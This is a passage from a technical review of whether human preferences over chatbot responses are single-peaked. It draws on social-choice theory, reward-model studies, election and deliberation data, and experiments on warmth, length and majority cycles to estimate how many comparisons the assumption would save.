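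The Borda score also depends on which responses the language model generates. If the model never generated c in the first row, a would win. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and that these near-copies can change the rewards of other responses. Suppose four people out of five rank a, b, c and the fifth ranks b, c, a. Then a wins 80% of its comparisons and b wins 60%. With four near-identical versions of c in the data, b's rate rises to 84% while a's stays at 80%, so b gets the higher reward even though the median peak is still a.

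*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflict with majority rule is milder in practice, because developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair of responses. The paper proves that if every pair has exactly one recorded judgment, the reward model gives the highest score to any response that wins all its comparisons.

But the winner among the recorded answers may not be the winner among the people. Suppose a randomly chosen person answers each pair in the first row of the table. Then a wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and b wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the answers form a cycle and all three responses get equal scores. So with one answer per pair, b is still slightly more likely than a to come first.

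Majority votes solve this problem. If several people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's verdict, the fitted model ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win, a method called the Copeland rule. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems use majority labels of this kind. With those labels, a would come first in both rows. For an odd number of people with single-peaked preferences, their peaks would be enough to identify the top response, but not to determine how the others should score.

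### Where the problems do match

Ranking a long list of responses to a single prompt is the closest match in existing practice. One person sees a fixed list, the developer wants the whole ranking, and a program could choose each comparison after seeing the previous answer. If someone knew the axis, eight comparisons would be enough to produce the 36 pairs that InstructGPT's developers extracted from a ranking of nine. Finding an axis is difficult because nine responses from a language model may differ in accuracy, tone and length at the same time.

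These results are a better match for choosing the setting of one adjustable trait, because the developer creates the axis. A chatbot could write the same answer at nine lengths, or at nine levels of technical detail, and search for a user's favourite by asking which of two versions they prefer. Jamieson and Nowak give the example of an eye test, in which a doctor finds a suitable lens among millions of possible prescriptions by repeatedly asking whether the next one is better or worse. In this setting, the developer needs to find only the user's peak and doesn't need Borda scores.

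Zhang and colleagues did something similar in a survey of 15,000 people in five countries. For each of 60 everyday prompts, they prepared two responses at opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional and secular, and a balanced one in between. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and, for each one, picked a favourite from these three responses and a chatbot's default answer. The researchers averaged each person's choices to find that person's position on the dimension. This method assumes that a person's position carries over from one prompt to another, and a developer would have to assume the same to reuse a peak.

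If the developer can measure the trait, knowing a user's peak can even help score responses that nobody has compared. For example, a program can count the words in a new response and lower its score based on its distance from the user's ideal length. This relies on the stricter, cardinal version of single-peakedness. A length score also ignores whether the answer is correct, so the developer would still need an ordinary reward model for everything else, and single-peakedness wouldn't reduce the number of comparisons needed to train that model.

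## How often are real preferences single-peaked?

A developer can check whether people's preferences are single-peaked before relying on the assumption. For example, the developer could prepare nine versions of an answer, from shortest to longest, and ask a pilot group of 50 people to rank them all. The developer has to find these rankings by ordinary sorting, because the faster methods return a single-peaked ranking even when the person's preferences are not single-peaked.

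### What a pilot group can show

One way to measure this is to take three versions at a time and count how often a person ranks the one of middle length below the other two. Someone with single-peaked preferences never does this, and someone who ranks at random does it a third of the time. Nine versions give 84 sets of three, so even one person's ranking is informative.

A stricter measure is the share of people whose whole ranking fits the axis. Of the m! possible rankings of m items, 2^(m−1) fit, so some people's rankings fit by chance, especially on short lists. The table gives the probability that a random ranking fits.

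| Alternatives (m) | Random rankings that fit a given axis | Random pairs of rankings that share some axis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 33% | 83% |
| 5 | 13% | 58% |
| 9 | 0.07% | 3.5% |

With three or four alternatives, a good fit is weak evidence that preferences are single-peaked, and it is weaker still if the developer picks the axis after seeing the rankings. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, note that if nobody reports ties, the best axis always fits at least the share of people shown in the middle column. Each ranking fits that share of all possible axes, so the average axis fits that share of the group, and the best axis must fit at least as many people as the average. With three alternatives, some axis will therefore always fit at least two thirds of people's rankings, so finding one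 that fits two thirds is no evidence that preferences are single-peaked.

Choosing the axis in advance avoids this problem, and that is easy when the axis is word count. For other traits, the developer can find the axis using half of the group and test it on the other half.

Mistakes, by contrast, make preferences look less single-peaked than they are. Suppose people have single-peaked preferences over nine versions, but each accidentally swaps two neighbouring places in their ranking. If every single-peaked ranking and every such swap is equally likely, 44% of these people fail the strict test. The count of threes is less affected, since one swap makes at most 7 of the 84 sets fail.

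A group can also pass because everybody agrees. If all 50 people rank the nine lengths from shortest to longest, their preferences are single-peaked, but the developer could assume that the next person has the same ranking. Single-peakedness is useful when people have different peaks on a shared axis, so the pilot should also record each person's peak.

### Elections, charts and league tables

Conitzer knew of no empirical studies of how often voters' preferences are single-peaked, despite the idea's importance in political science. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Niclas Boehmer and Nathan Schaar later tested 6,000 "elections" for single-peakedness, each with 30 rankings of 15 alternatives. The rankings came from sources such as sports results, music charts and statistics about cities, rather than from people stating their preferences. In one dataset,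 the alternatives are martial arts fighters and each ranking is one week's league table.

Only 79 of the 6,000 elections (1.3%) were single-peaked, and most of the others were far from it. About 15% became single-peaked after removing at most four of an election's 15 alternatives, or at most 14 of its 30 rankings. Boehmer and Schaar had to remove up to 23 of the 30 rankings to make half of the elections single-peaked.

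These figures would rule out most of the savings from a known axis. With 15 alternatives, finding a single-peaked ranking and checking it takes up to 27 queries, while sorting takes up to about 41. The checked method therefore saves queries only if more than about two-thirds of people have rankings that fit the axis. Fewer than 15% of the elections meet that condition, even with the best possible axis.

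The 79 elections that passed did so because their rankings were nearly identical. Of the 79, 77 came from the fighters' league tables, which change little from week to week. In 78 of the 79, every ranking had the same alternative at the top. In 86% of the 79, the 30 rankings together had fewer than 50 pairwise disagreements with a consensus ranking, or under two per ranking out of a possible 105. Chance can't explain these results, because a random ranking of 15 alternatives fits a given axis about once in 80 million tries.

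This is why Boehmer and Schaar call these elections degenerate. The axis means little in such cases. When building it, their program placed the favourites near one end if it broke ties in a fixed way, and in the middle if it broke them at random.

In mathematical models of random rankings, single-peakedness is also more likely when people agree more. If people rank three alternatives independently and at random, a shared axis exists only if at least one alternative is never ranked last. The chance of this is about 5% for ten people and 0.01% for 25. With four alternatives and ten people, the chance of a shared axis is at most about 0.02%. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* proves that this chance remains very small for larger random elections. It is much higher under two models in which people's rankings resemble one another. In the Pólya urn model, rankings that have already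 come up are more likely to come up again. In the Mallows model, rankings cluster around a central one, and single-peaked elections become likely if the cluster is tight enough.

League tables are weak evidence about what people want from a chatbot, so the few tests on human preferences matter more. Boehmer and Schaar report three. In one, Regenwetter and colleagues found no evidence of single-peakedness in five-candidate presidential elections at the American Psychological Association. In another, Mattei found that 0.03% of elections built from Netflix film ratings were single-peaked. That figure exaggerates how poorly the assumption describes viewers, because a few people with unusual preferences can stop an election from being single-peaked even when everyone else fits the pattern.

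Sui and colleagues measured the share of voters in the 2002 Irish general election whose preferences were single-peaked. In two sets of more than 10,000 ballots with nine candidates, the best ordering of the candidates along one axis fitted fewer than 5% of voters. A two-dimensional version of single-peakedness fitted far more of them.

### Before and after discussion

Preferences over policies fit a line better than preferences over candidates, at least in the polls that List and colleagues analysed. In these polls, a random sample of citizens spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. They rank the options before and after the weekend. For each of 13 issues, List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single axis. The table averages their results by the number of options.

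| Options | Issues | Guaranteed share | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 67% | 75% | 74% |
| 4 | 8 | 33% | 48% | 62% |
| 5 | 2 | 13% | 24% | 35% |

The three-option results are hardly better than the guaranteed minimum. On the future of the British monarchy, 65% of participants fit the best axis both before and after the discussion, slightly below the minimum because some people reported ties. The other results are more impressive, but with four options, about half of the participants didn't fit even the best axis before the discussion.

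The best result came from an issue whose options have a natural order. Residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut considered how far towns should share their property-tax revenue. The four options, from least to most compulsion, were full local control, voluntary agreements, state incentives and state requirements. The share of residents whose preferences fitted this order rose from 52% to 80%.

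Across the 13 issues, agreement about the best option fell slightly on average, while the share of people on a common axis rose by ten percentage points, so this improvement didn't come from people agreeing on what to do. Participants who ended the weekend knowing more about the issue also showed larger increases. List and colleagues think discussion helps people see what they are disagreeing about. Rafiee Rad and Roy, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, argue from computer simulations that this view needs qualifying.

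Annotators who compare chatbot responses don't usually spend a weekend discussing them first, so the figures from before the discussion are probably the better guide. Those figures suggest that nearly half of people might not fit, even on revenue sharing, where the order of the options is fairly obvious. Discussion can also change the axis. The best axis after the weekend differed from the one before it on eight of the 13 issues.

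### Warmth

Some traits of AI responses, such as warmth, have a more natural order than most political options. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, that makes it act more like a friend. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, they could vary the model's manner from cold and formal (−1) to very warm and personal (+1).

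In a preliminary study, 297 people's ratings of the model's warmth rose steadily with the setting, which suggests that the axis is real. In the main trial, 1,996 adults in the UK talked to the model on weekdays for four weeks, with about 400 people at each of five settings. They found the model most engaging at +0.5, the second-warmest setting, and less appealing at the warmest.

The middle-to-warm range therefore won on average, but an average can peak even if many individuals' preferences don't. Suppose half of a group has a valley in its preferences and the other half has a peak, as in these invented ratings:

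| | Cold | Moderate | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the group | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Second half of the group | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| Average | 55 | 70 | 55 |

Conversely, the average can have a valley even when everyone's preferences are single-peaked. If half of a group rates the three levels 90, 40 and 10 and the other half rates them 10, 40 and 90, the averages are 50, 40 and 50. In the main trial, each participant experienced only one setting, so the results can't show whether any individual has a peak.

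Data from the preliminary study could show this. Participants talked to four versions of the model at once, each with a different setting, and ranked them by preference. If all 297 people ranked at random, about 99 of the rankings would be single-peaked, and the number would rarely exceed 115. A count well above that would be good evidence that many people have single-peaked preferences. Kirk and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to the rankings to estimate how well each setting does across the group.

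People at the warmer settings found the model more engaging than people at the colder ones did, but they didn't rate it as more helpful. Annotators who follow instructions to judge helpfulness might therefore show no clear peak in their preferences for warmth.

The appeal of warmth also faded. In the first conversation, the warmer settings scored 11 points higher for engagement than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points because people had tired of warm models and come to like cold ones more. A quick series of comparisons could therefore place a user's peak at a warmer setting than they would want after a month.

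### Length

The evidence on length comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that wasn't designed to look for peaks. The researchers invited back 530 people who had taken part in the PRISM study two years earlier. Each participant wrote a prompt, saw responses from four models and picked a favourite, then repeated this for three other kinds of conversation. Every extra 100 characters in a response multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57.

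That figure comes from a formula in which the effect of length always runs in the same direction. Taken literally, the formula multiplies a response's odds of being preferred by 91 if the response is 1,000 characters longer, and by more than 8,000 if it is 2,000 characters longer. Because the formula can't have a peak, a good fit doesn't show that people's preferences lack one.

The responses were also short, with average lengths from 262 to 355 characters, or roughly 45 to 60 words. If someone prefers answers of 150 words or more, their peak would not show up among responses this short. To find such peaks, the researchers would have needed to show each person several versions of the same answer, including some too long for almost anybody.

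A similar problem may affect findings about warmth. *PRISM-X*, again using a formula with no peak, found that people gave higher ratings to models that behaved more like a friend. This is compatible with the dial experiment if most responses were colder than people's ideal. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to a setting of about +0.3, which is colder than the average peak.

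### What people say they want

PRISM participants had also written a few sentences about how an AI system should behave. *PRISM-X* used a language model to extract pairs of opposites from these instructions and sorted the pairs into six axes.

| Axis | One pole | Other pole |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Short and direct | Elaborate and exploratory |
| Honesty | Accurate and based on evidence | Speculative or made up |
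| Civility | Polite and respectful | Blunt or rude |
| Neutrality | Balanced, without opinions | Willing to take sides |
| Restriction | Strong safety limits | Open and uncensored |
| Warmth | Friendly and human-like | Distant and machine-like |

People could plausibly prefer a moderate level of length, restriction or warmth to either extreme. They are less likely to prefer moderate honesty or civility, because few people want responses with some invented facts. People probably agree about which end of those two axes is better, so an ordinary quality score is enough for them.

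The researchers classified each person who mentioned an axis by which pole they favoured. This records the direction of a preference but not how far it goes. Someone who wants answers "as short as possible" and someone who wants them "fairly short" are assigned to the same pole, although only the second has a peak between the poles. The classification therefore can't show whether users' preferences are single-peaked.

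The instructions do suggest that people's wishes are fairly stable. About 22 months after writing them, 92% of participants agreed that the instructions still reflected their preferences. Nearly half made changes when the researchers let them, but most of the changes were small. Some made a rule depend on the task or topic, so a user's peak on one task or topic may not hold for others.

### Caution and political slant

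Neither the warmth experiment nor *PRISM-X* varied a model's caution or political slant in steps, so they don't show whether people's preferences are single-peaked on these axes. A direct test for caution could use four responses to a question about the safe dose of a medicine: a full answer, a full answer with warnings, general information without numbers, and a refusal. Many people's preferences would probably have a single peak along this line. But some people might want the full answer most and still prefer an honest refusal to general information, which they would find vague and a waste of time. Their preferences would have a valley at general information.

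Political slant could produce valleys in the same way. With a left-wing, a neutral and a right-wing response, a person's preferences are single-peaked unless they rank the neutral one last. Conitzer thinks voters' preferences over a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing candidate are likely to be single-peaked. But a reader who dislikes neutrality might prefer a frank argument from the other side to the neutral response.

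The neutrality axis in *PRISM-X* doesn't settle this, because it puts neutral responses at one pole and both left-wing and right-wing responses at the other. Zhang and colleagues' survey, which offered people a balanced response between two opposite values, is closer to the right design. But the part of the survey that located people on each value recorded only their favourite responses. Any favourite is compatible with single-peaked preferences, so a test has to record which response people rank last.

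### One line of disagreement in Community Notes

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, offers a different kind of evidence. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The system tries to find notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives its formula, which in the case of a single factor is:

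predicted rating = μ + α + β + p × q

Here μ is the overall average, α is how generous the rater is, and β is the quality of the note. The last term accounts for disagreement, where p is the rater's position on a political line and q is the note's slant. This term raises the rating when p and q have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The general formula allows several such factors, but one is enough to illustrate the method.

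Suppose 80% of raters have p = 0.5 and 20% have p = −0.5. Ignoring μ and α, a strongly slanted note with q = 1 and quality β = 0.1 gets 0.6 from the majority and −0.4 from the minority, for an average of 0.4. A neutral note with β = 0.3 gets 0.3 from everyone. A simple average would rank the slanted note higher, but Community Notes selects notes by β and so favours the neutral one.

This disagreement is one-dimensional, but that isn't the same as single-peaked preferences. When notes are equally good, slant is a divisive trait, and each rater's peak is at one end of the line or the other. When quality varies, preferences can also have valleys. For example, if the neutral note is very poor, most raters will prefer both slanted notes to it.

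Peaks between the ends appear if slanted notes also tend to be worse. Suppose a note's quality is −q², so that it falls increasingly steeply as the slant grows. The part of the rating that depends on the note is then

−q² + p × q = −(q − p/2)² + p²/4

The final term is the same for every note, so a rater ranks notes by how close their slant is to p/2, which is the one-dimensional ideal-point model. Whether a one-factor formula implies single-peaked preferences therefore depends on how quality and slant are related among the alternatives, as well as on the raters.

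The method also needs a great many ratings to estimate each rater's position and each note's slant. For AI responses, a developer would first have to check whether one factor explains most of the disagreement. Politics is probably that factor for notes on contested posts, but readers of a recipe or computer code may disagree about something else.

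## How many dimensions do preferences over AI responses have?

Two responses to the same prompt can differ in accuracy, tone, length, formatting and much else. Even so, people's tastes may not differ in many dimensions, because everyone might weigh those traits the same way. We therefore need to know both how many traits affect people's choices and how many of those traits people weigh differently.

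### Traits that affect choices

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) studied 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They had GPT-4o, a language model, suggest why each user preferred the answer they chose, which produced 4,469 different reasons. They then used GPT-4o to group similar reasons and kept the 21 groups that each appeared in at least 1% of the votes. These groups cover over 89% of the reasons. The most common are clarity (in 48% of votes), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

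The researchers also showed 50 people some of these votes and asked why the original user might have chosen the answer they did. Participants could pick several reasons from a short list, and they picked "other reason" only 8% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude from this that the 21 categories cover over 90% of human preferences. But the test shows only that people can usually find a plausible reason on a list for a stranger's choice. It doesn't measure how much people's tastes vary, and a reason everyone shares, such as accuracy, creates no disagreement.

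The categories can't show peaks directly, because the researchers told GPT-4o to phrase every reason as wanting more of something. Still, conciseness is on the list as well as thoroughness, at 15% of votes. We would expect to see both if people wanted a medium length and some answers were too long while others were too short, but also if some questions needed longer answers than others.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for traits in seven preference datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks down the difference between two responses into a few recognisable features. Each dataset had 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A simple formula based on these features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

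People liked direct answers and structured formatting in all the datasets, but other traits helped in one dataset and hurt in another. Jokes and informal language made answers more popular on Reddit but less popular in HH-RLHF and PRISM. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, often because the other response complied with a harmful request. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points.

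PRISM's results hint at a peak. Participants disliked responses that asserted definite opinions (−8 points) and responses that declined to express any opinion on controversial topics (−14), but they liked a neutral, formal tone (+9). On a scale from no opinion to strong opinions, the group's favourite thus seems to be somewhere in the middle. These figures are averages over many people and prompts, so they don't show that any one person's preferences have a single peak.

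### A hundred directions

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted dimensions mathematically in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. A language model represents a response as an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers. For each of 550,000 comparisons, the researchers subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most, and treated each direction as a separate reward function.

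The first direction did best overall. With a model based on Llama 3 8B, it got 86.9% of comparisons right on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 86.2% for an ordinary reward score trained on the same data. Later directions were better for some traits. With a smaller model, the tenth direction got 96% of comparisons about humour right, while the ordinary score got 69%.

Luo and colleagues then combined 100 directions, using five example comparisons to set the weight of each. On a test covering five traits, including humour and scientific rigour, this raised the smaller model's accuracy from 71% to 90%. Using more than 100 directions hardly helped.

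A hundred random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 85%, so most of the improvement came from having many directions to combine. Each "user" in this test was a criterion, such as humour, rather than a person. The results show that a reward model needs many dimensions to switch between criteria, but they don't show that people's tastes differ in 100 ways or that people disagree about how much those criteria matter.

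### One direction for everyone

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested for personal differences directly. Their low-rank reward model splits each person's weights on a few shared reward functions into a shared part and a personal part:

reward of a response for person u = e · V(w + d_u)

Here e is the response's embedding, V contains the shared reward functions, w contains the average person's weights, and d_u is the difference between person u's weights and that average. Weights can be negative, so one person can like what another dislikes. Setting every d_u to zero gives everyone the same reward function, and the resulting change in accuracy shows how much the personal terms contributed.

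The main test used 200 annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. An existing reward model, Skywork, predicted 64% of the annotators' held-out choices. The new model predicted 67%, and all of the improvement came from the shared direction. Removing the personal terms made no measurable difference, even for annotators with over 250 comparisons. LoRe, an earlier low-rank reward model, did worse than Skywork because it overfitted, predicting 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of new ones.

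The result was similar for PRISM, which has about a tenth as much data per person. In a separate analysis, one shared direction raised accuracy from 59% to 63% on PRISM and from 64% to 71% on Community Alignment.

A model might also fail to find personal tastes because it isn't sensitive enough. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with different tastes. They also altered PRISM's embeddings so that half the people liked a trait and the other half disliked it. The table shows how much more accurate predictions were with personal terms than with one shared direction.

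| Data | Gain from personal terms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Community Alignment | −0.07 ± 0.19 |
| Community Alignment, no penalty on large personal terms | −0.12 ± 0.24 |
| New annotators, after 5 comparisons each | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| New annotators, after 50 comparisons each | −0.5 ± 0.3 |
| PRISM, nothing planted | −3 |
| PRISM, opposite tastes planted | +30 |
| Artificial users with planted tastes | +39 |

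In another check, the researchers split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, nearly as many as the 67.2% predicted by the second half's own direction. The two halves seem to have the same preference for whatever this direction captures.

Eldagla and colleagues caution that their results don't rule out personal tastes that are weaker than the planted ones or that the embeddings represent differently. They used only two datasets and one underlying reward model. Even among the artificial users, the model matched only about half to their own tastes rather than someone else's.

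The planted tastes were also very strong. Even in the weakest version reported for PRISM, two responses differed on the planted trait by half their typical total difference. In an embedding of 4,096 numbers, real responses differ along a random direction by only about 1/64 of their total difference, so the planted trait varied roughly 32 times as much as a random trait would. The model can clearly detect large differences in taste, but the tests don't show the smallest difference it can detect.

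### Where personal peaks would show up

These results bear on single-peakedness because peaks on a shared axis would produce personal terms of just the kind the model looks for. Suppose two responses have positions x and y on an axis, and a person's reward for a response is minus its squared distance from their peak, θ. Their preference for x over y is then:

−(x − θ)² + (y − θ)² = y² − x² + 2θ(x − y)

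The first part, y² − x², is the same for everyone, and the second part differs between people only because their peaks differ. For example, if x is 0.2 and y is 0.6, the first part is 0.32. For a reader whose peak is 0.3, the second part is −0.24, so the total is positive and the reader prefers x. For a reader whose peak is 0.7, the second part is −0.56, so the total is negative and the reader prefers y.

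Reward Basis Decomposition can represent such preferences exactly if the embedding contains both the trait and its square. The shared direction would then capture the square and the average peak, and the personal terms would capture how far each person's peak is from the average. The personal terms should have improved the predictions if people had well-separated peaks on an important trait, or if some traits were divisive.

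A simple example gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy should improve when a model accounts for people's peaks. Suppose responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on some trait, half of readers have their peak at 0.4, and the other half have theirs at 0.6. The two groups disagree whenever the midpoint between two responses is between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens for 36% of random pairs. On those pairs, a model that ignores the difference is wrong about one group, or half of readers. If the trait determined every choice, ignoring people's peaks would therefore lower accuracy by 18 percentage points. If it determined one choice in ten, the loss would be 1.8 points, which should still have been visible in the Community Alignment results. If it determined one in a hundred, the loss would be about 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

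This assumes the model can learn each person's peak accurately, which is harder when the trait rarely affects their choices. So the results are good evidence against a shared axis that often determines people's choices, but not against one that matters only occasionally.

The embedding is another possible weakness. If it doesn't represent a trait, the model can't detect people's peaks on it. If it represents the trait but not its square, people with different peaks should still get different personal terms, because those with higher peaks choose the response with more of the trait more often. But the model would fit their choices less well, making the differences harder to find. The experiment with planted tastes doesn't resolve this, because Eldagla and colleagues built the tastes from directions in the embedding and didn't plant any peaks. Giving artificial users different ideal amounts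 of a trait such as formality would be a more direct test. Lopsided peaks might also need more than one personal term.

The formula also suggests another explanation for traits that help in one dataset and hurt in another. Rewriting it as 2(x − y)(θ − (x + y)/2) shows that more of a trait helps if the midpoint of the pair is below the person's peak and hurts if it is above. Jokes could therefore help in one dataset and hurt in another even if everyone wanted the same number, as long as responses in the second dataset contained more of them. The simpler explanation, that people on Reddit want more jokes than people testing a chatbot, seems more likely.

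### Many tastes, one quality or weak tastes?

These findings have three plausible interpretations. People's tastes might differ in many ways, each too small for the model to learn from a few hundred comparisons. People might mostly agree on which responses are better. Or people might have personal tastes that depend so much on the prompt that they don't carry over to other prompts.

The clearest evidence of stable personal tastes comes from Movva and colleagues, who also used Community Alignment. They estimated how much the effect of each trait varied between annotators. The most divisive trait by far was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. After 16 conversations, adjusting the predictions for each annotator's taste on this trait made them up to 1.1% better at separating preferred from rejected responses.

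This doesn't really contradict the results of Eldagla and colleagues. Movva and colleagues had to learn only one number per annotator, for a trait they already knew to be divisive, while Reward Basis Decomposition also had to discover the relevant traits. Both studies suggest that personal tastes make only a small difference to predictions. Formatting is probably the best candidate for a shared axis in this dataset, but a developer could ask users whether they prefer lists or paragraphs.

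The *PRISM-X* experiment also suggests that most of what people want is shared. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everyone's pooled earlier choices and another that also adapted to each participant. When participants chose among first responses from four models, they picked the personalised model's 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%. After longer conversations, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the original model on a 100-point scale, and the personalised model 5.8 points higher. Pooled training provided about three-quarters of the personalised model's improvement.

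Raw ratings can make people's tastes look more different than they are. *PEARL* (2026) calculates each PRISM user's average rating for each of 21 models and finds that these averages had a standard deviation of over 13 points across users, even for the model on which users agreed most. But some people give higher ratings than others, and PRISM users wrote their own prompts, so two users' averages could differ even if they would rank the same responses the same way.

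Shared quality doesn't explain everything, since the shared direction predicted only about 67% of choices in Community Alignment. Some of the remaining choices are probably inconsistent. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, and by a rough conversion of the reported figures, their ratings and rankings agreed on about 78% of pairs. That level of inconsistency may not explain all the remaining choices, and some could reflect preferences that depend on both the person and the prompt. For example, someone might want a short recipe but a long explanation of a medical test. A model that gives each person the same weights for every prompt would largely miss such preferences.

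The evidence best supports a combination in which many traits affect quality, people largely agree about how to weigh them in a given setting, and personal tastes add a little. None of the three interpretations would make single-peakedness very useful. If tastes differ in many dimensions, or if everyone shares a single standard of quality, assuming single-peakedness saves no comparisons for small sets of responses. If people's peaks move with the prompt, the developer has to find them again for each one.

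### Majority cycles

A majority cycle would be stronger evidence against single-peakedness than a failure to find personal terms. If an odd number of people had single-peaked preferences on the same axis, a majority would prefer the median of their favourite responses in the cycle to each of the others. Any cycle among an odd number of people therefore proves that no axis fits everyone.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no pair is tied, as with an odd number of people, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every set of three responses is enough to find out whether there are any cycles. A cycle shows only that at least one person's preferences aren't single-peaked along a shared line, and there may be such people even when there are no cycles.

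Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can give the majority's choice the higher score in every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycles. They also show that, for three or more people with random preferences, the probability of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

They prove this under two assumptions about how people's rankings arise. In the first, called impartial culture, each person independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Cycles then become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Three people who rank three responses this way produce a cycle one time in 18. Nine responses contain three separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 16%. With 99 responses, it is at least 85%.

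The second assumption, the Luce model, allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a weight, and each person builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses, with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within limits that don't depend on the number of responses, so no response can be overwhelmingly better or worse than the rest.

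Both assumptions give every possible ranking some chance of occurring, but single-peakedness rules out most of them. If people's preferences were single-peaked, the chance of a cycle would be zero for any number of responses. The theorems can't show whether real preferences contain cycles, because people's rankings may be less varied than the theorems assume.

### Cycles in human data

Cycles seem to be rare in human data. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) counts sets of three alternatives whose majority preferences form a cycle and finds very few in most of its datasets, which include election rankings and people's ratings of jokes.

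*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports a cycle among three early chatbots in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. But the votes come from different people judging answers to different prompts. One chatbot might beat another on coding questions and lose to a third on poetry, so the cycle is weak evidence of how people would rank responses to the same prompt.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 32 models fit the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by a specific larger margin, determined by the first two results. Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in the results broke this rule, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). The excess was largest for coding prompts. Xing suggests that people may overlook important differences when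 answers are hard to evaluate, but notes that combining different people and prompts could produce the same pattern.

Single-peaked preferences can break this rule without a majority cycle, so a violation isn't evidence against single-peakedness. Suppose 40% of people rank responses a, b, c from best to worst, 30% rank them c, b, a, and the remaining 30% put b first and are evenly split between a and c. All of these rankings are single-peaked. Response b beats a by 60% to 40% and c by 70% to 30%. From these two results, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 61% of people prefer a to c, but only 55% do.

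*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds another departure from the Bradley–Terry model in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' scores predicted, though correcting for this barely changed the models' ranking. The paper's explanation is that similar models are easier to compare because they differ in only a few details. Two very different answers are harder to choose between because each may be better in several ways. This fits the idea that responses differ along many dimensions. It also suggests that people's answers may be less reliable than the simplest noise models predict when the responses are far apart.

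In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that combines an ordinary score with a part that can represent cyclic preferences. With one small language model, Gemma 2B, it improved accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 1.23%. Huang and colleagues describe human preferences as often cyclic, but their experiments used artificial data and benchmarks. The improvement might come from the model's greater flexibility rather than from cycles in what people want.

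A proper test would have an odd number of people rank the same three or more responses to one prompt. Existing datasets don't quite allow this. PRISM users rate several responses to the same prompt, but each user writes their own prompts. In Community Alignment, several people judge the same responses to some prompts, but the dataset records only each person's favourite.

### Cycles in AI models' answers

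AI models often judge responses in place of people, and their judgments can form cycles too. According to *ELSPR* (2025), this tends to happen when the responses are too similar for the judge to tell apart reliably, or when each response is best in a different way. For example, one may be the most rigorous but the least detailed.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a single model may draw on several rankings. Each ranking is consistent, but combining choices based on different rankings can produce a cycle, just as combining different people's votes can. A cycle in an AI model's answers therefore isn't evidence about human preferences. In datasets that mix human and AI judgements, such as the one Luo and colleagues used, any cycles could come from the AI judge.

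## How many comparisons would the assumption save in practice?

The saving depends on what people compare. Responses to an ordinary prompt differ in too many ways to lie along one line, but a developer can produce responses that do by deliberately varying a single trait. The four budgets below cover a pair of responses, a slate of nine, sixteen settings of one trait, and the same sixteen settings with unreliable answers. They are calculated from the worst-case counts for one person, not measured in real reward-model training.

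### Two responses or nine

With two responses to a prompt, the assumption saves nothing. Judging the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference again would take 40,476 answers either way.

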